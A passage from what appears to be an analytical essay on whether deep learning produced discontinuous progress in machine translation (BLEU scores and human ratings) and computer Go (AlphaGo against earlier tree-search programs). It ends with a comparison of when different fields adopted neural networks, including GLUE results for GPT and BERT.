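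It had actually improved. Entrants in 2012 also translated an older set of sentences, the progress test, which NIST had kept for comparisons between years. Teams had to translate it blind and then delete every file connected with it, so they could not tune their systems to it. A system from the American company BBN scored 40.9 on the new Arabic sentences and 49.5 on the old ones. That is a difference of 8.6 points for one system in one year, more than the best reported score on the progress test rose from 2008 to 2012:

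| Progress test, best reported score | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 41.9 | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Chinese to English | 30.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 |

Scores therefore rose by about 1.9 points a year for Arabic and 0.8 for Chinese before neural translation became competitive. These rates are rough. The best entries of 2008 combined several systems while those of 2012 did not, which makes progress look slower than it was. NIST also reported only teams that took part in 2012 and at least one earlier year, which excludes Google, the team with the best scores for both languages in 2008.

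The scoring program also changed. BLEU penalizes translations that are shorter than a reference translation, and NIST used four references of different lengths. In 2008 the program compared each translation's length with that of the shortest reference. From 2009 it used the reference closest in length, as IBM's original version of BLEU did (NIST, 2009). In the 2008 results, which include both versions, Google led a joint entry by IBM and the University of Maryland by 0.3 points under the old rule and by 2.3 under IBM's.

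Scores for different languages are even harder to join. In 2012, the best systems scored 26.7 for Farsi, 23.7 for Dari and 11.2 for Korean, on tests with the same number of sentences as the new Arabic test. A score can be low because the language is hard to translate into English, because it has little training data, or because few teams worked on it.

Constantin's 2017 finding that neural networks had brought no clear gain in BLEU rested on this kind of comparison. She compared the high Arabic score of 2008 with the 2012 scores on the new test, then added Google's neural scores for translation from English into French and German. The NIST scores came from before neural translation was competitive, so they could not show what it had added. She also seems to have misdated one of them, since she gave 32 as the top Urdu score for 2008. The best entry that year got 22.8, and NIST (2009) lists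 a combination of systems at 31.9.

### How neural translation differs

The older systems were mostly phrase-based. They learned from millions of translated sentences which short phrases correspond to which, and assembled each new translation out of such phrases. A neural system has no table of phrases. One network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and another, the decoder, writes the translation one word at a time. The probability of a translation Y of a sentence X is a product:

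P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) · P(y₂ | y₁, X) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Each output word depends on the whole source sentence and on the words the decoder has already produced. A third part, called attention, calculates how much weight to give each source word at each step.

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) report in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that neural systems used to be less accurate than phrase-based ones, especially with very large training sets. They were also slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence. Google's system split rare words into pieces to handle them better, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". To discourage omissions, it lowered the score of candidate translations produced with too little attention to some of the source words. Its encoder and decoder had eight layers each, and training a basic English–French model took about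 six days on 96 graphics processors.

### Old and new systems on the same sentences

WMT, a yearly contest in translating news, provides a fairer comparison. Wu and colleagues collected published scores on its 2014 test sentences and added their own:

| System | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Earlier neural, one model | 31.5 to 39.2 | 16.5 to 20.6 |
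| Earlier neural, several models combined | 35.6 to 40.4 | |
| Google neural, one model | 39.0 | 24.6 |
| Google neural, eight models combined | 41.2 | 26.3 |

Neural translation clearly raised BLEU on both language pairs. For French, the gain was gradual. The first neural system to pass the phrase-based score combined several models to do so, and passed it by half a point. A later neural system reached 40.4, and Google's added only 0.8 points to that. Google's French entry alone looks like an ordinary small improvement because other neural systems had already made most of the gain. For German, all the earlier neural systems in the table scored below the phrase-based one, and Google's single model beat it by almost four points. However, Google describes that phrase-based system as a competitive baseline, not as the best available, so the gain over the actual record may have been smaller.

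The University of Edinburgh's neural systems improved just as quickly. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, list the effect of each change to their English–German system on the 2015 test sentences:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Basic neural system | 22.4 |
| With artificial training data | 25.8 |
| With four saved versions of the model combined | 27.5 |
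| With a second model that writes the sentence backwards | 28.1 |

The largest gain came from back-translation. The team took 3.6 million German sentences from news sites, had an existing system translate them into English, and added the resulting pairs to 4.2 million real ones. The English half of each new pair contained machine errors, but the German half, which the system was learning to write, was real German. For Romanian, with only 600,000 real pairs, all the changes together raised the score for translation into English by 11.2 points. Gains of this size within one method are as large as the gap between neural and phrase-based systems, so phrase-based systems could have scored higher in a comparison made a year earlier.

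Edinburgh's neural system came first for English to German in the 2016 contest, both on BLEU and in the human ranking. For Russian to English, however, human judges ranked Edinburgh's neural system fifth of ten, while a hybrid that used neural models inside a phrase-based system tied for first. As in speech recognition, putting a neural network inside the older design sometimes worked well.

The same paper shows why WMT scores from successive years can't be joined either. Edinburgh's final English–German system scored 28.1 on the 2015 sentences and 34.2 on the 2016 sentences. On a chart of each year's winning score, those six points would look like progress, although the system was the same. If anything, the 2015 score should have been inflated, because the team had used those sentences during development.

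### What Google's raters saw

Google also asked people fluent in both languages to judge the translations. They saw a source sentence with several translations side by side and scored each from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A score of 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning but might contain grammatical mistakes. For each of six language directions, Google compared its existing phrase-based service, the new neural system and a human translator on 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news sites.

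| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap to human closed | Reduction in distance from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
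| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

Google announced a 60% reduction in translation errors, by which it meant that the neural system closed 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translator. Its raters scored translations rather than counting errors. Measured against a perfect score, the shortfall fell by only 25 to 49%. But a perfect score may be an unreasonable target, since the human translators averaged only about 5, which Google attributes to ambiguous sentences and to raters and translators of varying skill. The improvement was large by either measure and appeared in all six translation directions. However, the sentences were fairly simple, and the raters saw each one in isolation. Google left longer and harder texts for later work.

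This comparison doesn't depend on an earlier trend, just like the one between AlexNet and the runner-up in 2012, but it includes any gain Google got from spending more on computation.

### Where BLEU and people disagree

On the 2014 English–French sentences, Google collected ratings for systems whose BLEU scores were also known:

| System | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 3.87 |
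| Neural | 40.4 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after extra training to raise BLEU | 41.2 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | | 4.82 |

The switch from a phrase-based to a neural system raised BLEU by 9% and closed 62% of the gap in ratings with the human translator. Extra training then added another 0.8 points of BLEU without improving the rating. If ratings had kept rising with BLEU at the same rate, they would have gone up by about 0.14. Google acknowledges that 500 sentences may have been too few to detect such a small difference. The extra training also rewarded the model for a score very similar to BLEU, so the result is better evidence about systems tuned to the measure than about strong systems in general. Google still left this training out of the systems it tested for its translation service because of the result.

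There were signs of trouble with BLEU before neural translation. In 2008, NIST also published scores on METEOR, a measure that can give credit for synonyms and for different forms of a word. Among the Arabic systems trained on the standard data, the Egyptian company Sakhr ranked 16th of 19 on BLEU but fourth on METEOR. This shows that the apparent distance between two systems can depend heavily on whether a measure requires the same words as the reference, though it doesn't prove that Sakhr's translations were good. NIST cautioned in 2008 and 2012 that no single measure captured every aspect of a system's performance.

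BLEU was still useful for ranking entries in a contest. In 2016, Edinburgh's BLEU rank was close to its rank from human judges in most of the eight translation directions it entered. The largest difference was for English to Russian, where it ranked first of eight on BLEU, but the judges placed it in a tie for second to fifth of 12. This was partly because the human ranking included online services that the BLEU ranking left out.

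### Which outcome fits each measure

For BLEU, the evidence lies between a continued trend and a modest one-time jump. Google's combined models scored 4.2 points above the phrase-based system for French and 5.6 points above it for German, about two years after the 2014 contest. At the 0.8 to 1.9 points a year seen on NIST's progress test, those gains would take between two and seven years. Subtracting the two years that had passed leaves a jump equal to zero to five years of progress. Assuming proportional rather than linear growth in BLEU raises the upper figure to about eight years, still below the ten that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. These figures are rough because the earlier rates come from other languages and from a test with four reference translations, while WMT used one.

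Human ratings fit a level shift better. The neural system closed more than half the gap between phrase-based and human translation in every language direction, both on Google's own sentences and on the public test. Earlier progress was probably slower, because phrase-based translation had been in use for many years, and if it had been closing the gap that quickly, little of the gap would have been left by 2016. The ratings can't confirm this, since the same raters never scored the systems of 2010 or 2012.

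Neither measure can show whether progress became faster in the long run. Edinburgh's gains came quickly, but a team can add back-translation to a system only once, so those gains may reflect the team catching up with what the new method could do.

Much of the material for a better test already exists. NIST (2013) released the progress tests, and the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive of language data, has kept translations by the systems that entered in 2008. Researchers could rebuild statistical systems from several later years, add neural systems from 2015 onwards, and ask one group of raters to score all the translations without knowing which system produced each one. The neural systems would need to be trained only on data from before the tests became public, because later data might contain the answers. Scoring Edinburgh's phrase-based, syntax-based and neural WMT systems from 2013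 to 2016 on a single test would help show whether the older methods were still improving when the neural ones passed them.

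## Computer Go: whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Strong human players have been a much steadier benchmark for Go programs than the changing sets of test sentences were for translation programs. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Many people saw this as the clearest case of deep learning breaking a trend. The win came roughly when expected if one extrapolates from the previous three decades of progress, but more than a decade early if one extrapolates from only the previous four years.

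In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. Weaker players can take handicap stones, so a program's strength can be measured by the number of stones it needs to beat professionals. Nick Wedd's site, computer-go.info, lists the public games between people and leading programs since 1986.

*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, puts these games on one scale by treating one amateur rank as one stone and one professional rank as a third of a stone. A 1-dan professional equals a 6⅓-dan amateur, and a 9-dan professional equals a 9-dan amateur. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½ stones, so a program that beats a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap plays at about amateur 5½ dan.

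The scale is rough because national ranks differ and a single game is weak evidence of a player's strength. People could also learn to exploit the older programs. In 1995, HandTalk, a leading program of the 1990s, beat strong young players who gave it a 13-stone handicap. Three years later, Jean-loup Gailly, a far weaker amateur than those players, beat it after studying its mistakes, even though he gave it at least 17 stones.

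### Hand-written rules and the Ing prizes

According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), the first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 the best ones played better than human beginners. These programs relied on stored patterns and hand-written rules, for example about whether an opponent could capture a group of stones. Faster processors made chess programs stronger by letting them look further ahead. Looking ahead worked poorly in Go because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had a quick way to judge who was winning.

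The best record of this period comes from the Ing Foundation in Taiwan, which ran a yearly tournament from 1985 to 2000. Each year's winning program played young trainee professionals, usually of about amateur 6-dan strength, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. Goliath won the prize for a 17-stone handicap in 1991. HandTalk won the prizes for 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and for 11 stones in 1997. From 1998 to 2000, three programs lost all nine games they played at nine stones. No program came near the top prize of 40 million Taiwanese dollars, well over a million US dollars, for winning without a handicap.

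Grace described this progress as a bit under one stone a year, but uneven. The record advanced by four stones in 1995 and by none in the last three years. The opponents also varied, and the 1995 group included a nine-year-old. When progress stalled from about 2000 to 2006, extra processing power had little effect on how well Go programs played, according to computer-go.info.

### Monte Carlo tree search

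Monte Carlo tree search removed the need for hand-written rules to judge a position. The program plays the game out from that position many times, choosing moves largely at random, and counts how often each side wins. These games are full of bad moves, but a position from which Black wins 60% of them is usually better for Black than one from which Black wins 40%.

The program stores its results in a tree of positions, and repeats four steps thousands of times before each move:

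1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves in the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. It plays a quick game from there to the end, called a playout.
4. It updates the win count of every position along the path.

It then plays the move that it has tried most often. Much depends on what "promising" means in the first step. A program that always followed the move with the best results so far might abandon a good move after two unlucky playouts. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule that balances the two aims. For each move, the program calculates:

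w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that began with the move, w is how many of them it won, N is the total number of playouts for all moves, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and, after 100 playouts, move A has won 36 out of 60, B has won 15 out of 30 and C has won 4 out of 10. The scores are 0.88, 0.89 and 1.08, so the program tries C next. C has the worst results, but ten playouts are too few to rule it out. As the playouts accumulate, the second term shrinks and the program concentrates on the moves that win most often.

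Playouts are also easy to divide among many processors, so Go programs could use large computers again. In August 2008, MoGo, running on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. According to Grace, in the middle of the range, a program won about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power. The gain from each doubling of computing power shrank as programs got stronger.

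### Zen's rise and the slow years

Zen, which the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima had begun around 2005, soon led the field. It appeared in March 2009 on KGS, an internet server that ranks people and programs by their results. According to *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, it quickly reached 1 dan on a four-core machine and contained a lot of hard-coded Go knowledge. Tree search had therefore not entirely replaced human expertise.

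yoyoma (2010), in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, a forum post, records that Zen was the first program to hold each of the ranks from 1 to 3 dan. By June 2011 it held 5 dan in fast games, on six linked computers with 26 cores in total. It was about one stone weaker in slower games, but reached 5 dan in those too by January 2012. Some of this rise came from the extra hardware.

The speed of progress surprised people who knew the programs well. In *Provocative Question*, Ingo Althöfer recalled that several tree-search programmers had expected the method to hit a limit rather soon, and that he had believed them. The Go player John Tromp bet in 1997 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won the bet by beating Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010 (Ball 2012, *Computers are very good at the game of Go*), but lost a rematch against Zen 3–1 in January 2012. Chris Ball, a Go player, wrote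 that only about 100 active tournament players in the United States were clearly stronger than Zen.

When Go programs reached 5 dan in June 2011, 19 of the 30 voters in a forum poll, *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), expected a consistent 6 dan within a year, and it took about nine months. In March 2012, 22 of the 27 voters in a second poll, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), expected 7 dan within two years. One forum member wrote that even two years would be a major slowdown, but reaching 7 dan took almost four.

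Games against 9-dan professionals tell the same story. The table gives results for programs other than AlphaGo, taken from computer-go.info:

| Date | Professional | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | Chun-Hsun Chou | MoGo won one of four games with 7 stones |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya | Zen won with 5 stones, then with 4 |
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida | Crazy Stone won with 4, Zen lost with 4 |
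| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda | Crazy Stone won with 4, Zen lost with 4 |
| March 2015 | Chikun Cho | DolBaram won with 4, Crazy Stone lost with 3 |
| March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi | Zen won with 3, DarkForest lost with 3 |
| July 2016 | Cho Hye-Yeon | Zen won with 2 |
| Late 2016 | Chikun Cho | Zen won one of three games without a handicap |
| July 2017 | Chun-Hsun Chou | Zen won both games without a handicap |

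For three years, the best programs needed a four-stone handicap. In a poster for the public in the spring of 2015, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015) said that programs had caught up with professionals at shogi but were still only about amateur 5 or 6 dan at Go.

### From move prediction to AlphaGo

Neural networks entered the field in late 2014, when Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained an eight-layer network to predict professionals' moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 86% of games without looking ahead. The Go programmer Martin Müller wrote at the time on his blog, *Martin's Computer Go Adventures*, that such networks were very promising for improving Monte Carlo programs. In October 2015, a program that always played its network's first choice came third at a Japanese tournament, according to computer-go.info's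 *2015 CGF Open* (2015).

AlphaGo combined two kinds of network with tree search. David Silver, Aja Huang and their colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Nature* in January 2016. They trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from KGS games until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Finally, they used games between copies of this stronger network to train a value network, which estimates from a position alone who will win.

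During a game, AlphaGo uses the policy network to focus its search on promising moves, so it spends less time on the other 200 or so. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a playout. The single-machine version's Elo rating on DeepMind's scale fell from 2,890 to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the playouts.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in October 2015. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. Huang (2016) announced the 5–0 win to other Go programmers on 27 January in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

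Grace notes that a three-game match doesn't prove AlphaGo was better than Ke Jie. But in October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke. If the older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the new one should win more than half. She therefore dates superhuman Go to 2017.

### Evidence of a break

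The *Nature* paper's strongest evidence is a tournament between programs with five seconds per move. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games, or 99.8%, on a single machine. Even when Crazy Stone started with four extra stones, AlphaGo won 77% of the games. The ratings were:

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, on many machines | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, on one machine | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
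| Pachi | 1,298 |

DeepMind estimated that 230 points equaled about one amateur rank on KGS. By that estimate, AlphaGo was 4.2 ranks ahead of Crazy Stone when running on one machine and 5.3 ranks ahead when running on many machines. The best programs had gained about one rank in the previous four years.

Ratings like these can be unreliable. Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, looked at ratings from a server where Go programs play one another. In *CGOS source on github* (2021), he concluded that the Elo model was "too wrong for this data" to fix easily. The four-stone games are better evidence because they don't require a rating formula, and they also point to a lead of more than three ranks.

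Experts were surprised too. In *Notch one more for computers*, Wei quotes a 1997 newspaper prediction that a computer victory at Go might take a hundred years. By 2014 the usual guess was much shorter, but Coulom still expected it to take about another decade. After the Fan Hui match, the president of the British Go Association called AlphaGo's advance a "large, sudden jump in strength".

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, gave less weight to the surprise at AlphaGo's success. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), he pointed out that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously and that some had expected success sooner. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told him it would take at most five years.

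### Adjusting for hardware, data and team size

Brundage's main objection was that AlphaGo had far more resources than its rivals. Crazy Stone used somewhat fewer than 48 CPUs and no GPUs, while AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, whereas individuals, pairs or small university groups wrote most Go programs. DeepMind's large collection of KGS games may also have given it an advantage. Brundage therefore argued that the tournament compared two different records, one for small teams with modest computers and one for a large team with a huge computer.

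He drew on DeepMind's own tests, which gave AlphaGo two seconds per move on different hardware:

| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Brundage observed that the version of AlphaGo with one graphics processor was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no stronger than the newest Zen. It rated about 250 points, or roughly one rank, above Crazy Stone. Additional hardware alone therefore raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength.

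But the same tests weaken his argument. A second graphics processor added 557 points, which put AlphaGo about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone on a machine a small team could have afforded. Going from two graphics processors to 280 added only 430 more. The version with one graphics processor was probably weak because 40 parallel searches had to share it, so it is a poor basis for comparison.

Earlier programs also ran on large computers. MoGo's supercomputer in 2008 had more CPU cores than AlphaGo's largest version, yet MoGo still needed a nine-stone handicap against an 8-dan professional. AlphaGo's GPUs did far more arithmetic, but a tree-search program without neural networks had little use for them. Crazy Stone would therefore have had less usable computing power than AlphaGo even on the same hardware.

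Over the next two years, it became clear that playing at professional strength did not require a data centre once people knew how to do it. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Zen won a game without a handicap against Chikun Cho in late 2016, running on one server with four graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's training run, however, was one of the largest of its time.

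Brundage's claim that AlphaGo was not alone is better supported. In the months before the Fan Hui announcement, one or two people at Facebook had raised their program to a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks above its level a few months earlier. In January 2016, an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly with the help of neural networks. Deep learning was already raising the record again, though by much less than AlphaGo did.

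### The jump in years

AI Impacts' formula subtracts the years since the last record, and its starting point is Zen's win over Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in March 2012. That win corresponds to 5.5 dan on the common scale.

AlphaGo won eight of its ten formal and informal games against Fan Hui, and four of five against Lee. Both scores are 80%, which implies a lead of about 240 Elo points, or roughly one rank. Fan's professional rank is equivalent to 6.7 dan and Lee's to 9 dan, so AlphaGo was at about 7.7 dan in October 2015 and 10 dan in March 2016. The tournament between programs gives a third estimate, if Crazy Stone's 6 dan on KGS counts as the old record.

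The prior rate of progress could be taken as the one stone a year that Grace found over three decades. It could also be taken from the slower period on KGS, where the best rank held by a program rose from 6 dan in March 2012 to 7 dan in January 2016, or one rank in 3.8 years.

| Measure of AlphaGo's strength | Gain since March 2012 | Jump at one stone a year | Jump at the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
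| Fan Hui games, October 2015 | 2.2 stones | −1 year | 5 years |
| Games against programs, 2015 | 5.3 stones | 2 years | 16 years |
| Lee Sedol match, March 2016 | 4.5 stones | 1 year | 13 years |

At the long-run rate, AlphaGo was slightly behind schedule when it beat Fan and almost exactly on schedule when it beat Lee. The PASCAL VOC record followed the same pattern. At the slow rate, two of the three results exceed the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires to call a result a discontinuity.

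The slow rate could easily have been even lower, because Zen probably needed neural networks to reach 7 dan and the older method alone may have made less progress. At a tenth of a stone a year, the Lee Sedol match would be 41 years ahead of the trend. The handicap games from 2012 to 2015 show no progress at all, and with a rate of zero the formula has no finite answer.

The result from games against programs deserves the least weight because it would place AlphaGo at more than 11 dan in October 2015, above the level it showed against Lee after five more months of improvement. The Lee Sedol match is the best evidence of the three because it tested AlphaGo against a player near the top of the human scale. But the estimate would change by about a rank if AlphaGo had won one more or one fewer game, and stones are probably worth more Elo points among professionals than among amateurs.

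The long baseline is better for judging whether AlphaGo was unusual given the history of computer Go, which included earlier stalls and bursts of progress. The new method clearly made a difference when compared with the short baseline, which is the better test of its effect because it is closer to what tree search could have achieved by itself in the next few years.

### Tree search and networks compared

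The rate of one stone a year is an average over periods of very different progress. On the common scale, HandTalk's win with 11 stones in 1997 corresponds to between 5 and 6 kyu, and MoGo's win over Kim in 2008 to about 1 kyu. That is a gain of 4.7 stones in almost 11 years, or 0.4 a year. From then until Zen's win over Takemiya, the record rose by 5.3 stones in 3.6 years, or 1.5 a year. Tree search therefore more than tripled the rate of progress. The true difference is probably larger, because the slower period includes the first two years of tree search.

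Deep learning produced an even steeper rise. The record went from 5.5 dan in March 2015 to about 10 dan a year later. Excluding AlphaGo, the rise was slower but still rapid. Zen's result against Cho in late 2016 puts Zen at about 8.5 dan. That is three stones above the March 2015 record, a gain of 1.8 stones a year, which is slightly faster than in the best years of tree search. According to *Zen19K 8d*, Zen reached 8 dan on KGS after it gained its own value network, so it was partly following AlphaGo's published design.

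Tree search covered more of the distance from beginner to champion than deep learning did. It raised programs by about ten stones over roughly six years, from the level of HandTalk to that of a strong amateur. Deep learning added four or five stones before programs passed the best human players. The change of slope in 2006 was smaller in stones a year, but it lasted longer. A forecaster who looks for breaks only around 2012 would miss this earlier one, which involved no deep learning.

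After March 2016, games against humans could no longer measure the pace of progress. According to a poster in the forum thread *Zen team to hold press conference November 9*, Huang told a Go congress that AlphaGo gained about one rank a month. Posters in another thread, *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock*, objected that DeepMind's chart exaggerated AlphaGo's lead because it stretched the scale by placing the weakest professionals above the strongest amateurs.

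DeepMind's Elo ratings avoid that problem but come from games between its own programs. They rise from 3,144 for the version that beat Fan to 3,739 for the one that beat Lee, 4,858 for a version from early 2017 and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. The first increase equals 2.6 ranks, close to the 2.3 stones implied by the human opponents. The later increases suggest that progress stayed fast for at least another year, but they can't be checked in the same way, so nobody can say how many stones the later versions could have given Lee.

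### Two extrapolations

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage reports the forecast without describing the data behind it and counts it as one year off. Judged by the Ke Jie match instead, it was two years off. Either way, a simple trend line was more accurate than most expert guesses.

Extrapolating Zen's ranks on KGS gives a similar date. Ball lists them as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. A straight line fitted to these ranks rises by 1.3 ranks a year and reaches 10 dan, AlphaGo's level against Lee, in late 2015.

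Yamashita's forecast was close on the final date but far off along the way. By March 2015, his trend line had reached about 9 dan, while the best programs were still at 6 dan. Extrapolating from there at the slow rate since 2012 would have put 10 dan about 15 years away. Coulom's guess of another decade was therefore reasonable given recent progress, and Yamashita's date was nearly right because a burst of progress made up for a stall. His forecast is good evidence that the long-run trend was useful, but it does little to show that anyone could have foreseen the stall and the burst.

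Extrapolating from hardware alone gave a much worse forecast. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn made such a forecast in 2008, after MoGo beat Kim. One of MoGo's programmers had told him that doubling the program's computation gave it a 63% win rate against the original version. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone, so a full stone required four times the computing power, or about four years of progress in chips. Kim thought an eight-stone handicap would be hard for him, which left eight stones to make up, or 32 years at four years per stone.

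Hearn knew his estimate left out improvements in the method, but guessed they might shorten the wait by only a decade. AlphaGo beat a stronger player than Kim less than eight years later. Yamashita's line did better because the past results already reflected better algorithms and larger computers as well as faster chips, so he didn't have to predict each one.

### What the adjustment can answer

Adjusting for hardware and effort is useful for comparing algorithms, such as estimating how much better AlphaGo's method was than Zen's on the same machine. A forecaster who wants to know when a program will beat the world champion needs the unadjusted record. AlphaGo had a large budget, and its win over Lee counts regardless of how much of its improvement came from hardware.

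Brundage later had the same problem with his own predictions. In early 2017, he gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year the best median score on a set of Atari video games would be between 300% and 500% of a human tester's. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, marked this as correct because a system called Ape-X had scored 434%. But Ape-X used a great deal of computation. The best system with resources similar to those of 2016 had reached only 223%, so the forecast would have been wrong if it had included a limit on computation.

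The adjustment can still help a forecaster who predicts resources separately. In 2014, progress from tree search had slowed, small teams wrote the leading programs, and Google had just bought DeepMind. According to Brundage, experts at a meeting on game AI about a year before AlphaGo's win generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another group could speed up progress. They had identified what was missing from the trend line, but to forecast a date they would also have needed to predict when a company would decide to spend the money.

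## Why fields adopted deep learning in different years

Deep learning took over Go three years after image recognition and seven years before weather forecasting. The table gives three dates for each of eight fields: when a neural network first came close to the record, when one first broke it (the adoption date), and when most of the leading entries used one.

| Field | First competitive neural result | Adoption date | Most leading entries |
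|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Mid-1990s (shallow networks) | About 2011 | By 2014 |
| Image recognition | 2012 (1998 for handwritten digits) | 2012 | 2013 |
| Machine translation | 2014 | 2014–2016, depending on the languages | 2016 or 2017 |
| Go | 2015 | 2015 | 2016 |
| Chess | 2017 | 2017 in DeepMind's own match, 2020 on rating lists | 2020 |
| Language understanding | 2014 | By 2018 on most tests | 2018 |
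| Protein structure | 2016 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Weather forecasting | 2022 | 2022 | No regular contest to count |

Some of these dates are debatable. The speech network of 2011 may not have beaten every rival system, and conventional chess programs kept pace with neural ones for more than two years after AlphaZero's match. The time between the first good result and general use also varied a lot. Speech researchers had competitive neural networks about 15 years before their field switched to them, whereas image recognition switched in about a year, according to Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*

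### Pretrained language models in 2018

GLUE is a set of nine tests of English, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from existing datasets that had between 634 and 393,000 labelled training examples. Their baselines were already neural networks, so for most of these tests the change in 2018 was from one kind of deep learning to another. The exception was a test of whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing, where TF-KLD, a matrix-factorization method from 2013, had the best score, 86.0, until a neural network reached 89.3 in October 2018.

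The new idea was to train a network on unlabelled text before training it on labelled examples. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues argued that labelled data for language tasks was scarce but unlabelled text was abundant. Their network, GPT, first learned to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, adjusting all its weights on the labelled examples for each task.

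GPT could use only the words to the left of the one it was predicting. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) removed this restriction in *BERT*. They picked 15% of the words and word pieces in a text at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover them from the context on both sides. The training text had 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then took at most an hour per task on one of Google's AI processors.

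| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best baseline with no pretraining beyond single words | 63.7 |
| April 2018 | Best baseline with some pretraining | 68.9 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | BigBird, a variant of BERT | 83.9 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| | Human estimate | 87.1 |

If the distance between the GLUE score and 100 counts as an error rate, it halved 1.4 times in about 15 months, twice the average pace on ImageNet after 2012. But GLUE had no earlier trend to compare with, and on average its launch baseline was weaker than the best earlier results on the individual tests. Devlin and colleagues give a better comparison on eight of the tests, where the best earlier results averaged 74.0, GPT 75.1 and BERT 82.1. GPT improved on the earlier results by only about one point, and most of the gain came with BERT four months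 later. A smaller BERT, the same size as GPT, averaged 79.6, so well over half of BERT's gain over GPT came from reading in both directions or from the extra training text, rather than from a larger network.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance on GLUE by paying non-experts to learn each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. They consider the estimate conservative. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced harder tests because the top GLUE score had passed this estimate within about a year of the benchmark's release.

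Nangia and Bowman also measured how far pretraining could replace labels. With at most 500 labelled examples per test, BERT scored 68.5, almost as high as the best launch baseline trained on the full training sets. Using all the labels raised BERT's score by another 12 points.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

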